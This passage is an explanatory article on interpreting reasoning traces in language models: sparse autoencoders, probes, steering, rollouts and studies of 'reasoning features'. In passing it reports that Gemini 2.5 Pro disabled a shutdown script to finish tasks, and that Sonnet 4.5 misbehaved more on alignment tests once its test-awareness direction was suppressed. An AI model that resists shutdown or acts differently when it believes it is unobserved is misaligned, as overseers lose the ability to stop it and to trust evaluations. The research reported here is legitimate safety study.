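# Interpreting Reasoning Traces: Features, Beliefs and Errors in a Model's Chain of Thought

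## Reasoning traces and the tools for looking inside them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. The trace can run from a few lines for a school sum to thousands of words for a competition problem. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples of reasoning models, and the approach caught on because models that write at length before answering solve problems they otherwise get wrong. Because the trace is in plain language, it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, want to know how closely the trace matches the process that produced the answer. They examine the trace alongside the numbers inside the model, and they alter one or the other to see what happens to the answer.

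### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It makes one forward pass for each new token, turning every token so far into a vector and sending these vectors through a stack of layers. A vector is a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models, and it can have tens of thousands in large ones. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A trace is the text this loop produces before the model answers.

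Because sampling is random, the same question can yield different traces and answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and chose ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 (values below 1 favour the likelier tokens more strongly) and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. The traces they studied averaged 144 sentences, or 4,208 tokens.

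One pass through that model crosses 48 layers, and information within the pass moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A vector in layer 20 can draw on lower layers, at its own position or earlier ones, but never on layer 21. A chain of dependent calculations within a single pass therefore can't be longer than 48 layers, however long the text is. Writing a token lifts this limit because the token produced from the top layer's output becomes input to the bottom layer in the next pass. Over 4,208 tokens, the longest possible chain is about 200,000 layers.

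Only text carries over from one pass to the next. (Implementations store vectors from earlier positions to save time, but the model could recompute them from the text.) *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore describes the written tokens as the state of a computation. They hold what later passes need to continue, but they are not a log of what earlier passes did and can omit most of the work in a pass.

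Most interpretability tools come from the study of single forward passes. In late 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind explained why these tools do not simply carry over to reasoning traces. Sampling is random and has no derivative, so methods that use gradients to trace influence backwards stop at the sampling step. Even sketching the causal diagram is awkward, because the model's tendency to write "wait" and the presence of "wait" in the text it has already written are separate but closely linked causes. Experiments are also difficult. Resampling from an early sentence often produces a wholly different trajectory, which leaves little to compare line by line, and inserting a sentence the model would not have written may make its later behaviour unrepresentative.

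The team nonetheless thinks the problem is tractable, and starts by comparing the sentences in a trace to activations, the numbers inside the network. Activations are intermediate states between an input and the next token, much as sentences are intermediate states between a question and its final answer. Bogdan and Macar, summarising their own work, give two practical reasons for using the sentence as the unit: a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and a sentence often puts forward a single proposition. Other researchers split traces at line breaks or paragraphs, so a "step" varies in size between studies.

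### A sum about pens

The following problem and the model's error are invented for illustration. Three boxes hold 14 pens each, 12 of the pens are broken, and the rest go into bags. How many bags do they fill? Of the 42 pens, 30 are usable, so they fill 10 bags of 3 or 6 bags of 5. Suppose the model multiplies wrongly and writes 32 instead of 42.

| | Bags of 3 | Bags of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 3 × 14 = 32 | 3 × 14 = 32 |
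| Subtract | 32 − 12 = 20 | 32 − 12 = 20 |
| Divide | 20/3, not a whole number | 20/5 = 4 |
| Next | "Wait", then 3 × 14 = 42 and 42 − 12 = 30 | no recheck |
| Answer | 10 (right) | 4 (wrong; it should be 6) |

Both columns contain the same error. With bags of 3, it leads to an answer that includes two thirds of a bag, which is visibly wrong. With bags of 5, the wrong total divides evenly, so the later steps look fine even though the final answer is wrong.

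### Reading a single pass

Nearly every tool for reading activations starts from the *residual stream*, the vector that a transformer holds at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it and adds a result back:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

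Here $x^{l}$ is the stream at the input to layer $l$. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each layer only adds to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

The individual numbers in these vectors rarely have a clean meaning. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions be nearly at right angles. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the methods, gives this as the reason one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A *feature* is such a direction, or a unit that detects it, that researchers interpret as standing for one concept or function.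 That interpretation needs separate evidence, because the geometry alone doesn't establish what a direction means.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find features. It encodes an activation $x$ into a much longer list $a$, keeps only a few entries of that list above zero, and decodes those few back into an approximation of $x$:

$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

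The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the original vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ while limiting the number of active entries, either with a penalty on their size or with a function $\sigma$ that keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then one feature's direction, and the matching entry of $a$ is its strength at that token. Researchers label the features after training, usually with an automatic summary of the passages where each one is active. In the pens trace, one might hope to find a feature for multiplication and another that is active at "Wait".

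A *transcoder* has the same sparse design but a different target. It receives the MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output:

$$\text{TC}(x^{\text{mid}}) \approx \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

An SAE describes what the stream contains at one point, while a transcoder describes what a layer does to it. Researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how one feature influences another. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A transcoder that predicts the MLP's outputs well may still rely on memorised shortcuts that the model does not use.

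Both tools are fragile approximations. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words in a sentence and compared the twenty strongest features before and after. For an SAE on a small distilled R1 model, swapping one content word for a synonym reduced the overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) to 0.49 on average across layers, which means roughly 13 of the 20 features remained. A full paraphrase reduced it to 0.20, or about 7 features. Some of this shift may come from the model rather than the SAE, since GPT-2, another model they tested, changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the single-word swaps. Even so, a label that depends on the writer's choice of synonym is weak evidence for a claim about reasoning, and researchers have good reason to try to falsify labels before relying on them.

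The DeepMind team was lukewarm about SAEs after spending much of 2024 on them. In *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team reports that it expected a classifier built on SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The team still finds SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. For questions stated in advance, it recommends building a dataset and trying simple methods first.

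The cheapest of those methods is the *linear probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen quantity from an activation $z$:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W_P z)$$

The model stays frozen while the probe is trained. To build a probe for arithmetic errors, one would collect the activations at the end of many steps, label each step right or wrong, and fit $W_P$. If the probe can separate wrong steps from right ones on new examples, the activations contain information about correctness in a simple form. The model may not use that information, though, and with enough training data the probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting something the model had already worked out.

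The usual metric for such a detector is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher score than a randomly chosen right step. For example, if a detector scores two wrong steps 0.9 and 0.4, and three right steps 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

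AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold for raising the alarm. It also ignores how rare errors are, which can make a detector look better than it is. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested a detector on true-or-false logic problems in which only 0.2% of the steps were wrong. Its AUROC was 0.76, well above chance, but at the threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps, it also flagged 79% of the right ones. In 10,000 steps, that would mean catching 19 of 20 errors and raising about 7,900 false alarms.

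The *logit lens* needs no training at all. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. The idea is to take the residual stream partway up the network and pretend that it is the finished product, applying the model's final normalisation step and its output matrix $W_U$:

$$p = \text{softmax}(x^{l}W_U)$$

The result is a ranking of tokens at layer $l$. Rankings taken just after "3 × 14 =" could show whether "42" came first in some middle layer before "32" overtook it. The method assumes that middle layers encode information in the same coordinates as the last layer, which is only roughly true. *MicroLens* (2026) describes two ways to fix this. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses the average effect of a layer's activations on the last layer.

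### Changing something

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines it with a clean prompt and a counterfactual prompt. For the pens, the clean prompt could have 14 pens to a box and the counterfactual one 15. The researcher runs both, then reruns the clean prompt with a single component's output $o$ replaced by its value $\tilde{o}$ from the other run, and measures the change in some output $F$, such as the logit for a given token:

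$$\Delta F = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

If patching one position in one layer makes the model favour 45 over 42 as the product, that position carried the number of pens per box. *Ablation* is the blunter version, which substitutes zero or an average value. Each test requires a new forward pass, so an exhaustive search through a large model is infeasible, and the search gets longer with every token of a trace.

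*Steering* adds a direction $v$ to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. Researchers commonly compute $v$ by averaging the activations over prompts that bring out a behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. The DeepMind essay describes a case in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on the company's existing alignment tests, but roughly 8% of the time after researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested. The direction can also come from an SAE feature, though in this case SAE features did no better than the difference of averages.

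*Rollouts* are the one basic tool made for whole traces. Take a prefix, meaning the question and the trace up to some step, let the model continue from there to a final answer, and repeat. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the value of a prefix $s$ as the probability that a continuation reaches a given answer, and they estimate it by counting:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(s \circ c_i)$$

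Each $c_i$ is one sampled continuation, $s \circ c_i$ is the prefix followed by that continuation, and $r$ is 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise. For the pens, rollouts from the line "3 × 14 = 32" would show how often the model recovers, and we would expect it to recover far more often with bags of 3 than with bags of 5. Comparing the counts before and after a sentence measures that sentence's effect.

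Sampling noise limits how small a difference such counts can detect. When the true rate is one half, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with the 50 rollouts that Du and colleagues used, and about 5 with the 100 used in *Thought Anchors*. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because each step needs its own batch of continuations. With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 model that Du and colleagues studied writes hundreds to more than a thousand steps, so they left out responses longer than 600 steps and did most of their work with thinking mode off.

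### Three kinds of evidence

The obvious reading of the "Wait" in the bags-of-3 trace is that the fraction led the model to notice its mistake. A researcher can support that reading with the wording of the trace, with activations, or with an intervention experiment. These kinds of evidence differ considerably in what they can establish.

The wording shows that "Wait" follows the fraction, but it would also do so if the model habitually wrote "Wait" after any division. Du and colleagues show how little the wording may reveal with two sentences from one trace on a geometry problem. Both voice a suspicion of error, the earlier one about the problem setup and the later one about the coordinates of a point. In rollouts, the earlier sentence left the chance of reaching the model's final answer unchanged, while the later one raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Traces can also be unfaithful, leaving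 out considerations that produced the answer. Many researchers still rely on the wording. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that about 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought explicitly use it as an interpretability technique on which their argument or system depends.

Activations give a second view of the model's reasoning, but this evidence is correlational too. Suppose a probe for "a mistake has occurred" jumps at 20/3. The model may have registered an error, or the probe may be responding to awkward fractions, which often came with errors in its training data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through a parallel case using the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that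 layer. This doesn't establish that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. The same limitation applies to SAE features and logit-lens readings. A feature may be strongly active and have no effect because a later layer cancels it.

Only changing one thing can show that it affects another. The pens example allows a simple test of this kind, since the two versions of the question differ only in the size of the bag. If researchers started many rollouts from the same slip, and the model wrote "Wait" often with bags of 3 but seldom with bags of 5, that would be strong evidence that the fraction was the trigger, obtained without looking inside the model. Removing the direction that the probe found and counting the "Waits" again would test whether that internal signal plays a part.

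The DeepMind team followed this order when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics tasks. The behavior looked like resistance to being switched off. The researchers first read the trace, which suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. They then changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model complied every time, which supported the idea that it had been confused.

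These experiments also have limits. A patched or steered activation may be one that the network never produces by itself, so the network's response may be an artefact. Joshi and colleagues add that a successful intervention shows an effect under the conditions tested but does not establish that researchers have found *the* mechanism. They also distinguish the average effect of a change from its effect in a single case, which is harder to determine. By sampling rollouts from just before "3 × 14 = 32", researchers can establish that the model usually gets the bags-of-5 problem right. Whether this particular trace would have reached 6 if the product had been correct also depends on random draws that never took place, so researchers report how often traces recover and seldom report what one trace would have done.

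## Which features are active during reasoning, and what they respond to

In reasoning traces, models tend to write "Wait" when they go back over a step and "therefore" when they draw a conclusion, so a feature active at those moments could be responding to the reasoning or only to the words. Much of the research on reasoning features is about telling these two possibilities apart, and it starts with a fairly standard procedure for finding candidate features.

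### From a trace to a shortlist

Researchers first run the model over a finished trace and pass the residual stream at every token, at one chosen layer, through an SAE. This gives a table with a row for each feature and a column for each token, and nearly all of its entries are zero. Here is an invented fragment from the point in the pens problem where the model rechecks its multiplication:

| Feature | Wait | , | 3 | × | 14 | = | 42 |
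|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

They then pool each row into one number per sentence, and the ranking of the features depends on the pooling method. The maximum is 9 for A and 6 for B, so A looks like the main feature of the sentence. The mean is about 1.6 for A and 3 for B, which reverses the order. Using only the last token's value gives zero for A.

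Pooling can also lose information about the step as a whole. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) reports that token-level features, whether taken from the last token or aggregated over the step, predicted most properties of a step no better than simple statistical baselines. An SAE trained on whole steps did better, and its features predicted whether a step was correct at least 10% more accurately than always guessing the more common label.

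Next comes a contrast. Researchers run the model over reasoning text and over some other text, and rank the features by how much their pooled activations differ. A common measure is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The comparison text limits what we can conclude from the ranking. If the comparison is web text, a feature for mathematical notation could score as high as a feature for deduction. Direct answers to the same problems would be a closer match, but they still lack the hedges and connectives of a reasoning trace.

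Researchers then read the passages where each top feature is most active and label the feature. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has published databases of such passages for SAEs trained on the full R1 model. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* gives examples that include features for backtracking, where the model doubts or abandons an earlier step. Finally, researchers steer with the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the label.

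### ReasonScore

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) compared different moments within the same text in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. About 85 features were active at a typical token, and together they accounted for 84.2% of the variance in the activations.

To locate moments of reasoning, the team compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and looked for words that R1 used much more often. They dropped words that are common in books and picked ten of the rest, words of the kind "perhaps" and "alternatively". Their metric, ReasonScore, rewards features that are active near these words and inactive elsewhere:

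$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg R})}$$

Here $\mu_i(D)$ is the mean activation of feature $i$ over a set of tokens $D$. The set $D_R$ contains every token in a window from two tokens before a reasoning word to three after it, and $D_{\neg R}$ contains all the others. Each fraction is the feature's share of the total activation in that set. The factor $H_i$ is an entropy that measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words:

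$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log |R|}\sum_{r \in R} p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

where $p_i(r)$ is the share that falls near word $r$. A feature that is equally active near all ten words has $H_i = 1$. If it is active near only two of them, equally, $H_i$ is about 0.30, and with the team's setting of $\alpha = 0.7$ its first term shrinks to 43% of its size. A feature that is active near "wait" alone has $H_i = 0$ and can't score above zero. The entropy factor therefore screens out detectors of a single word, but a detector of hedging words in general passes easily.

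Galichin and colleagues scored the features over 10 million tokens and kept the top 0.3%, about 200. After reading examples for each, they judged that 46 showed a clear pattern of uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered with these 46 one at a time, adding each direction at twice the feature's maximum activation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four.

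The team also tested the nine best features, plus one that shortened traces, on AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The table shows accuracy by majority vote over four answers, followed by the average trace length (in thousands of tokens) in brackets.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
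| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that amplifying certain reasoning features prolongs the model's thinking and is associated with better performance. But feature 61104, which they link to uncertainty, produced the largest gain while making traces slightly shorter on all three benchmarks. Its gain on AIME 2024 amounts to only four of the 30 problems. The MATH-500 gains are also somewhat inflated, because the team had picked these features for doing well on that benchmark.

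Galichin and colleagues also checked whether the features exist before a model learns to reason at length. They trained an SAE on the base Llama model and ordinary text, then continued its training on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. None of the 46 features had a close match in the starting SAE. After training on reasoning text alone, 4% had a match. After training on both, 51% or 60% did, depending on the order in which the model and text were introduced. This is decent evidence that fine-tuning changed something in the model, but weaker evidence that the features are new, since they acknowledge that their matching rule can miss a feature whose direction has rotated.

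### "Wait" in a recipe

ReasonScore starts from a list of words, so a high score doesn't show whether a feature responds to the words or to the thinking that goes with them. Suppose a feature is strongly active at "Wait" in the pens trace and someone has labelled it "doubt". We can begin to test the label with two more sentences, one that uses the word without expressing doubt, such as "Wait until the dough has doubled in size" in a recipe, and one that expresses doubt without the word, such as "Two thirds of a bag makes no sense, so the total must be off."

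| Sentence | Feature for the word | Feature for doubt | Feature for "Wait" used to express doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, 3 × 14 = 42" | active | active | active |
| Recipe | active | inactive | inactive |
| Doubt without "Wait" | inactive | active | inactive |

The pattern in the last column is possible because, by the middle layers, attention has mixed information from earlier tokens into the vector at "Wait". A feature can therefore respond to "Wait" as an interjection but not as a kitchen instruction. Such a feature would pass the recipe test while still depending on the word. An adequate test needs many sentences of each kind, with the doubt phrased in many ways.

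A feature that is active just before "Wait" can't be responding to that word, because the model hasn't written it yet, but it may help to produce it. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for such features at layer 15 of the same distilled model. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for two models, here the reasoning model and its base. They estimated how much each of the 32,768 features raised or lowered the probability that the next token would be some form of "wait", and kept the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

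When the features were steered on a single prompt, about three primes that add up to 100, whether a feature promoted or suppressed "wait" was a poor guide to its effect on the reasoning. Many that promoted the word just made the model repeat it over and over. Several that suppressed it had richer effects, such as sending the model back to its first approach or making it repeat "I don't know".

Troitskii and colleagues also steered with four of the features on 100 problems from MATH-500. All four lengthened the output, by a median of 21% to 45%. Accuracy was 81% without steering. It stayed between 79% and 84% with three of the features and fell to 61% with the fourth.

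A successful steering experiment doesn't settle what a direction means. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Someone who tried only one strength might have named the vector after that one task.

### Trying to break the labels

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied the logic of the recipe test on a large scale. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on text that merely borrows the phrases of reasoning, and stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

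The study covers 22 configurations across six open models, of which only the distilled R1 model is a reasoning model. The team took reasoning text from existing traces in a mathematics dataset and a general question dataset, and other text from a large web collection. They cut the passages to 64 tokens, took each feature's maximum activation in each passage, and kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's $d$ between the two kinds of text. In the 14 main configurations, these candidates did separate the two kinds, with an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04.

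The team then found the tokens where each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into the web passages. They tried several methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering short phrases throughout, and counted the strongest effect. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in the main configurations became more active, including those with effects as small as $d = 0.2$. Only 23% to 66% showed large effects ($d$ of 0.8 or more), and just 1% to 8% did in the two Gemma 2 models, which the team reports separately.

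Many candidate features needed more than a few stray words to activate. For these, Gemini 3 Pro examined each feature's top tokens and passages, guessed what the feature detects, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that fit the guess, which counted as a success if the feature reached half of its maximum activation on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature, which counted as a success if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds for each feature and could stop early after three successes of each kind.

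None of the 248 features that went through this process in the main configurations qualified as genuine. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal framing of a problem, as in "We are given".

It is striking that none of the 248 features passed, but the tests were very strict. A feature could follow reasoning closely in ordinary text and still fail because a capable adversary found a few exceptions. Ladner and Althoff's results suggest that many SAE features would fail the paraphrase test whatever their label. Pooling by the maximum also gives a high score to a feature that spikes only once, which may have biased the shortlist towards features that respond to cue words.

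Ma and colleagues also did not directly test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had verified. They used the same SAE for the distilled R1 model but chose candidates by Cohen's $d$ instead of ReasonScore. Their steering experiment used Gemma 3 12B, where amplifying the top three features one at a time never improved accuracy on AIME. On GPQA, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Two of those scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably damaged the model's output in general.

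### Why sparsity might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cues. They model an activation during reasoning as the sum of two parts:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything else about the reasoning, which varies from one trace to the next. It is Gaussian noise with a total variance of 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ directions at right angles to the cue. Suppose the SAE has already learned all $k$ directions, as the columns of a matrix $W$, and only has to choose a sparse code $z$:

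$$z^{\star} = \arg\min_z \lVert h - Wz\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The solution moves every coordinate of $h$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any coordinate smaller than that becomes exactly zero.

If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.1. The cue's coordinate drops from 1 to 0.9, which preserves 81% of its squared size. The rest of the reasoning has the same total squared size on average. If it is spread over 100 directions, a typical coordinate is about 0.1, and the code preserves about 15% of the total. With 900 directions, a typical coordinate is about 0.03, and the code preserves only about 0.04%.

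The argument depends on the cue having a stable direction and the reasoning having none. If doubt had its own direction, shared by all the ways of expressing it, the SAE could preserve it as easily as it preserves "wait". Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train. Researchers can use labelled data to check whether kinds of reasoning have stable directions.

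### Operations in the whole activation

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, sorting the steps of mathematical traces into eight operations based on the stages in George Pólya's *How to Solve It*. The operations include recalling a formula, deduction, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled spans of text in 500 to 700 correct traces for each model and dataset. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of the 84 spans they also labelled.

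For each span, the team took the model's whole activation and compressed it to seven dimensions chosen to separate the operations. The direction for an operation then runs from the average of all other spans to the average of that operation's spans, and a new span's score is its position along that line. The separation was best in the middle layers. The team compared these scores with classifiers that saw only a span's position in the trace, or only the words in it (AUROC, averaged over the operations):

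| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Words carry much of the information, but not all of it. When the team kept only spans containing vocabulary typical of a different operation, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was still 0.919. They also found that the vectors for common tokens shared by several operations were mixed together in the early layers, separated by operation in the middle layers, and mixed again at the end. Blocking the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it weakened the signal for the operation, so the model builds part of that signal from context.

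In the pens example, this suggests that the middle layers would register "3 × 14 = 32" as arithmetic even though the product is wrong. Directions fitted on correct traces had an AUROC of 0.955 on spans with factual errors, compared with 0.971 on similar spans without errors. An operation label therefore gives little information about whether the step is right.

GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good enough reader could recover them without any activations. The word-only classifiers count words within the span but ignore their order and the preceding text. Beating these classifiers shows that the activations represent the passage in context, which we would expect from any competent language model. It doesn't show that the model uses the operation to decide what to do next, and Jeong and colleagues did not try steering with their directions.

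Their result is compatible with Ma and colleagues' because the two teams tested different things. Ma's team tested SAE features one at a time, while Jeong's team used labels to combine information from the whole activation. Deduction could be spread over dozens of features, each tied to its own phrases, and still have a clear direction overall, a possibility Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The two studies also used very different standards. An AUROC of 0.937 means that about one in sixteen pairs of positive and negative examples is ranked in the wrong order, whereas a handful of failures could disqualify one of Ma's features.

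One result does count somewhat against the sparsity argument, however. Jeong and colleagues repeated the analysis without the supervised compression, using only general-purpose compression and the class averages, and still reached 0.938 for Qwen3-8B. This suggests that operations have fairly stable directions, at least in mathematical traces, whereas the theory assumes they don't. It would be worth using an adversary like Ma's to test whether these directions hold up against text written to fool them.

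### Reading neurons instead

Part of the trouble may lie with SAEs, and in late 2026 researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic made the case for going back to a simpler unit. An MLP neuron is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP. Leaving out constant terms, the MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j h_j(x)\,w_j$$

The number $h_j(x)$ is the neuron's activation, and $w_j$ is a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream in proportion.

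Interpretability researchers had largely given up on neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, even by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. This estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on where one draws the line between one function and two. Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixing of unrelated things arises because neurons start responding to related inputs during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

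In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026) put more weight on what a neuron adds to the residual stream than on what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. Judged by what they add, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

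Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons accounted for it almost completely, so neurons explained the choice as compactly as SAE features did. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers used the MLP's summed output, where the contributions of individual neurons are already mixed.

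Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so a description that just says "the word wait" could do well on that test.

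SAEs could still be useful despite these findings. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably represent more concepts in the residual stream than it has dimensions, but that doing the same in the neurons would create too much interference. If that is right, researchers still need a tool to separate the concepts in the residual stream, which is where the reasoning studies apply their SAEs.

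For reasoning traces, the main change would be to build the table of features by tokens with neurons instead of SAE features. Researchers would no longer have to train an SAE for each model and layer. They would also lose nothing in reconstruction, whereas the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained left about 16% of the variance unexplained. The sparsity argument wouldn't apply, because no penalty determines the units. The table would be much bigger, with about 459,000 rows for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Ranking units by how differently they activate on reasoning text and web text would remain risky, since a neuron that responds to "Wait" separates the two as well as an SAE feature does. Where labelled examples exist, neurons may not be the best detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful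 text less well than trained classifiers, though better than keyword search.

By looking at neurons, researchers could also observe directly what leads the model to write "Wait" and what "Wait" leads it to do next. In the pens trace, one neuron might be active at 20/3 and make "Wait" a likelier next token, while another is active at "Wait" and makes the model more likely to multiply again. Researchers could switch off each in turn and count how many rollouts still reach 42. They might have to switch off a whole group to see any effect, because Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

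## What answer the model leans towards partway through

A feature can show what kind of work a model is doing at a step without showing which answer the model leans towards. Researchers therefore estimate the model's *belief* partway through a trace, meaning a probability distribution over the possible final answers at a given prefix. The term doesn't imply that the model consciously believes anything. The three main ways to estimate this distribution can give different results at the same prefix.

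### Stopping the model, reading it, or letting it continue

*Forced answering* cuts the trace short and makes the model answer at once. The researcher adds some text $e$ to the prefix $s$ that closes the reasoning and opens the answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and reads off the probability of each possible answer $a$:

$$b_{\text{forced}}(a \mid s) = P(a \mid s \circ e)$$

A probe leaves the text alone. It takes the activations $h_1, \dots, h_t$ over the prefix and predicts which answer the model will eventually give, using a function $f$ that researchers fit on finished traces:

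$$b_{\text{probe}}(a \mid s) = \text{softmax}\big(f(h_1, \dots, h_t)\big)_a$$

The third estimate comes from rollouts, and is the share of continuations from the prefix that end at each answer.

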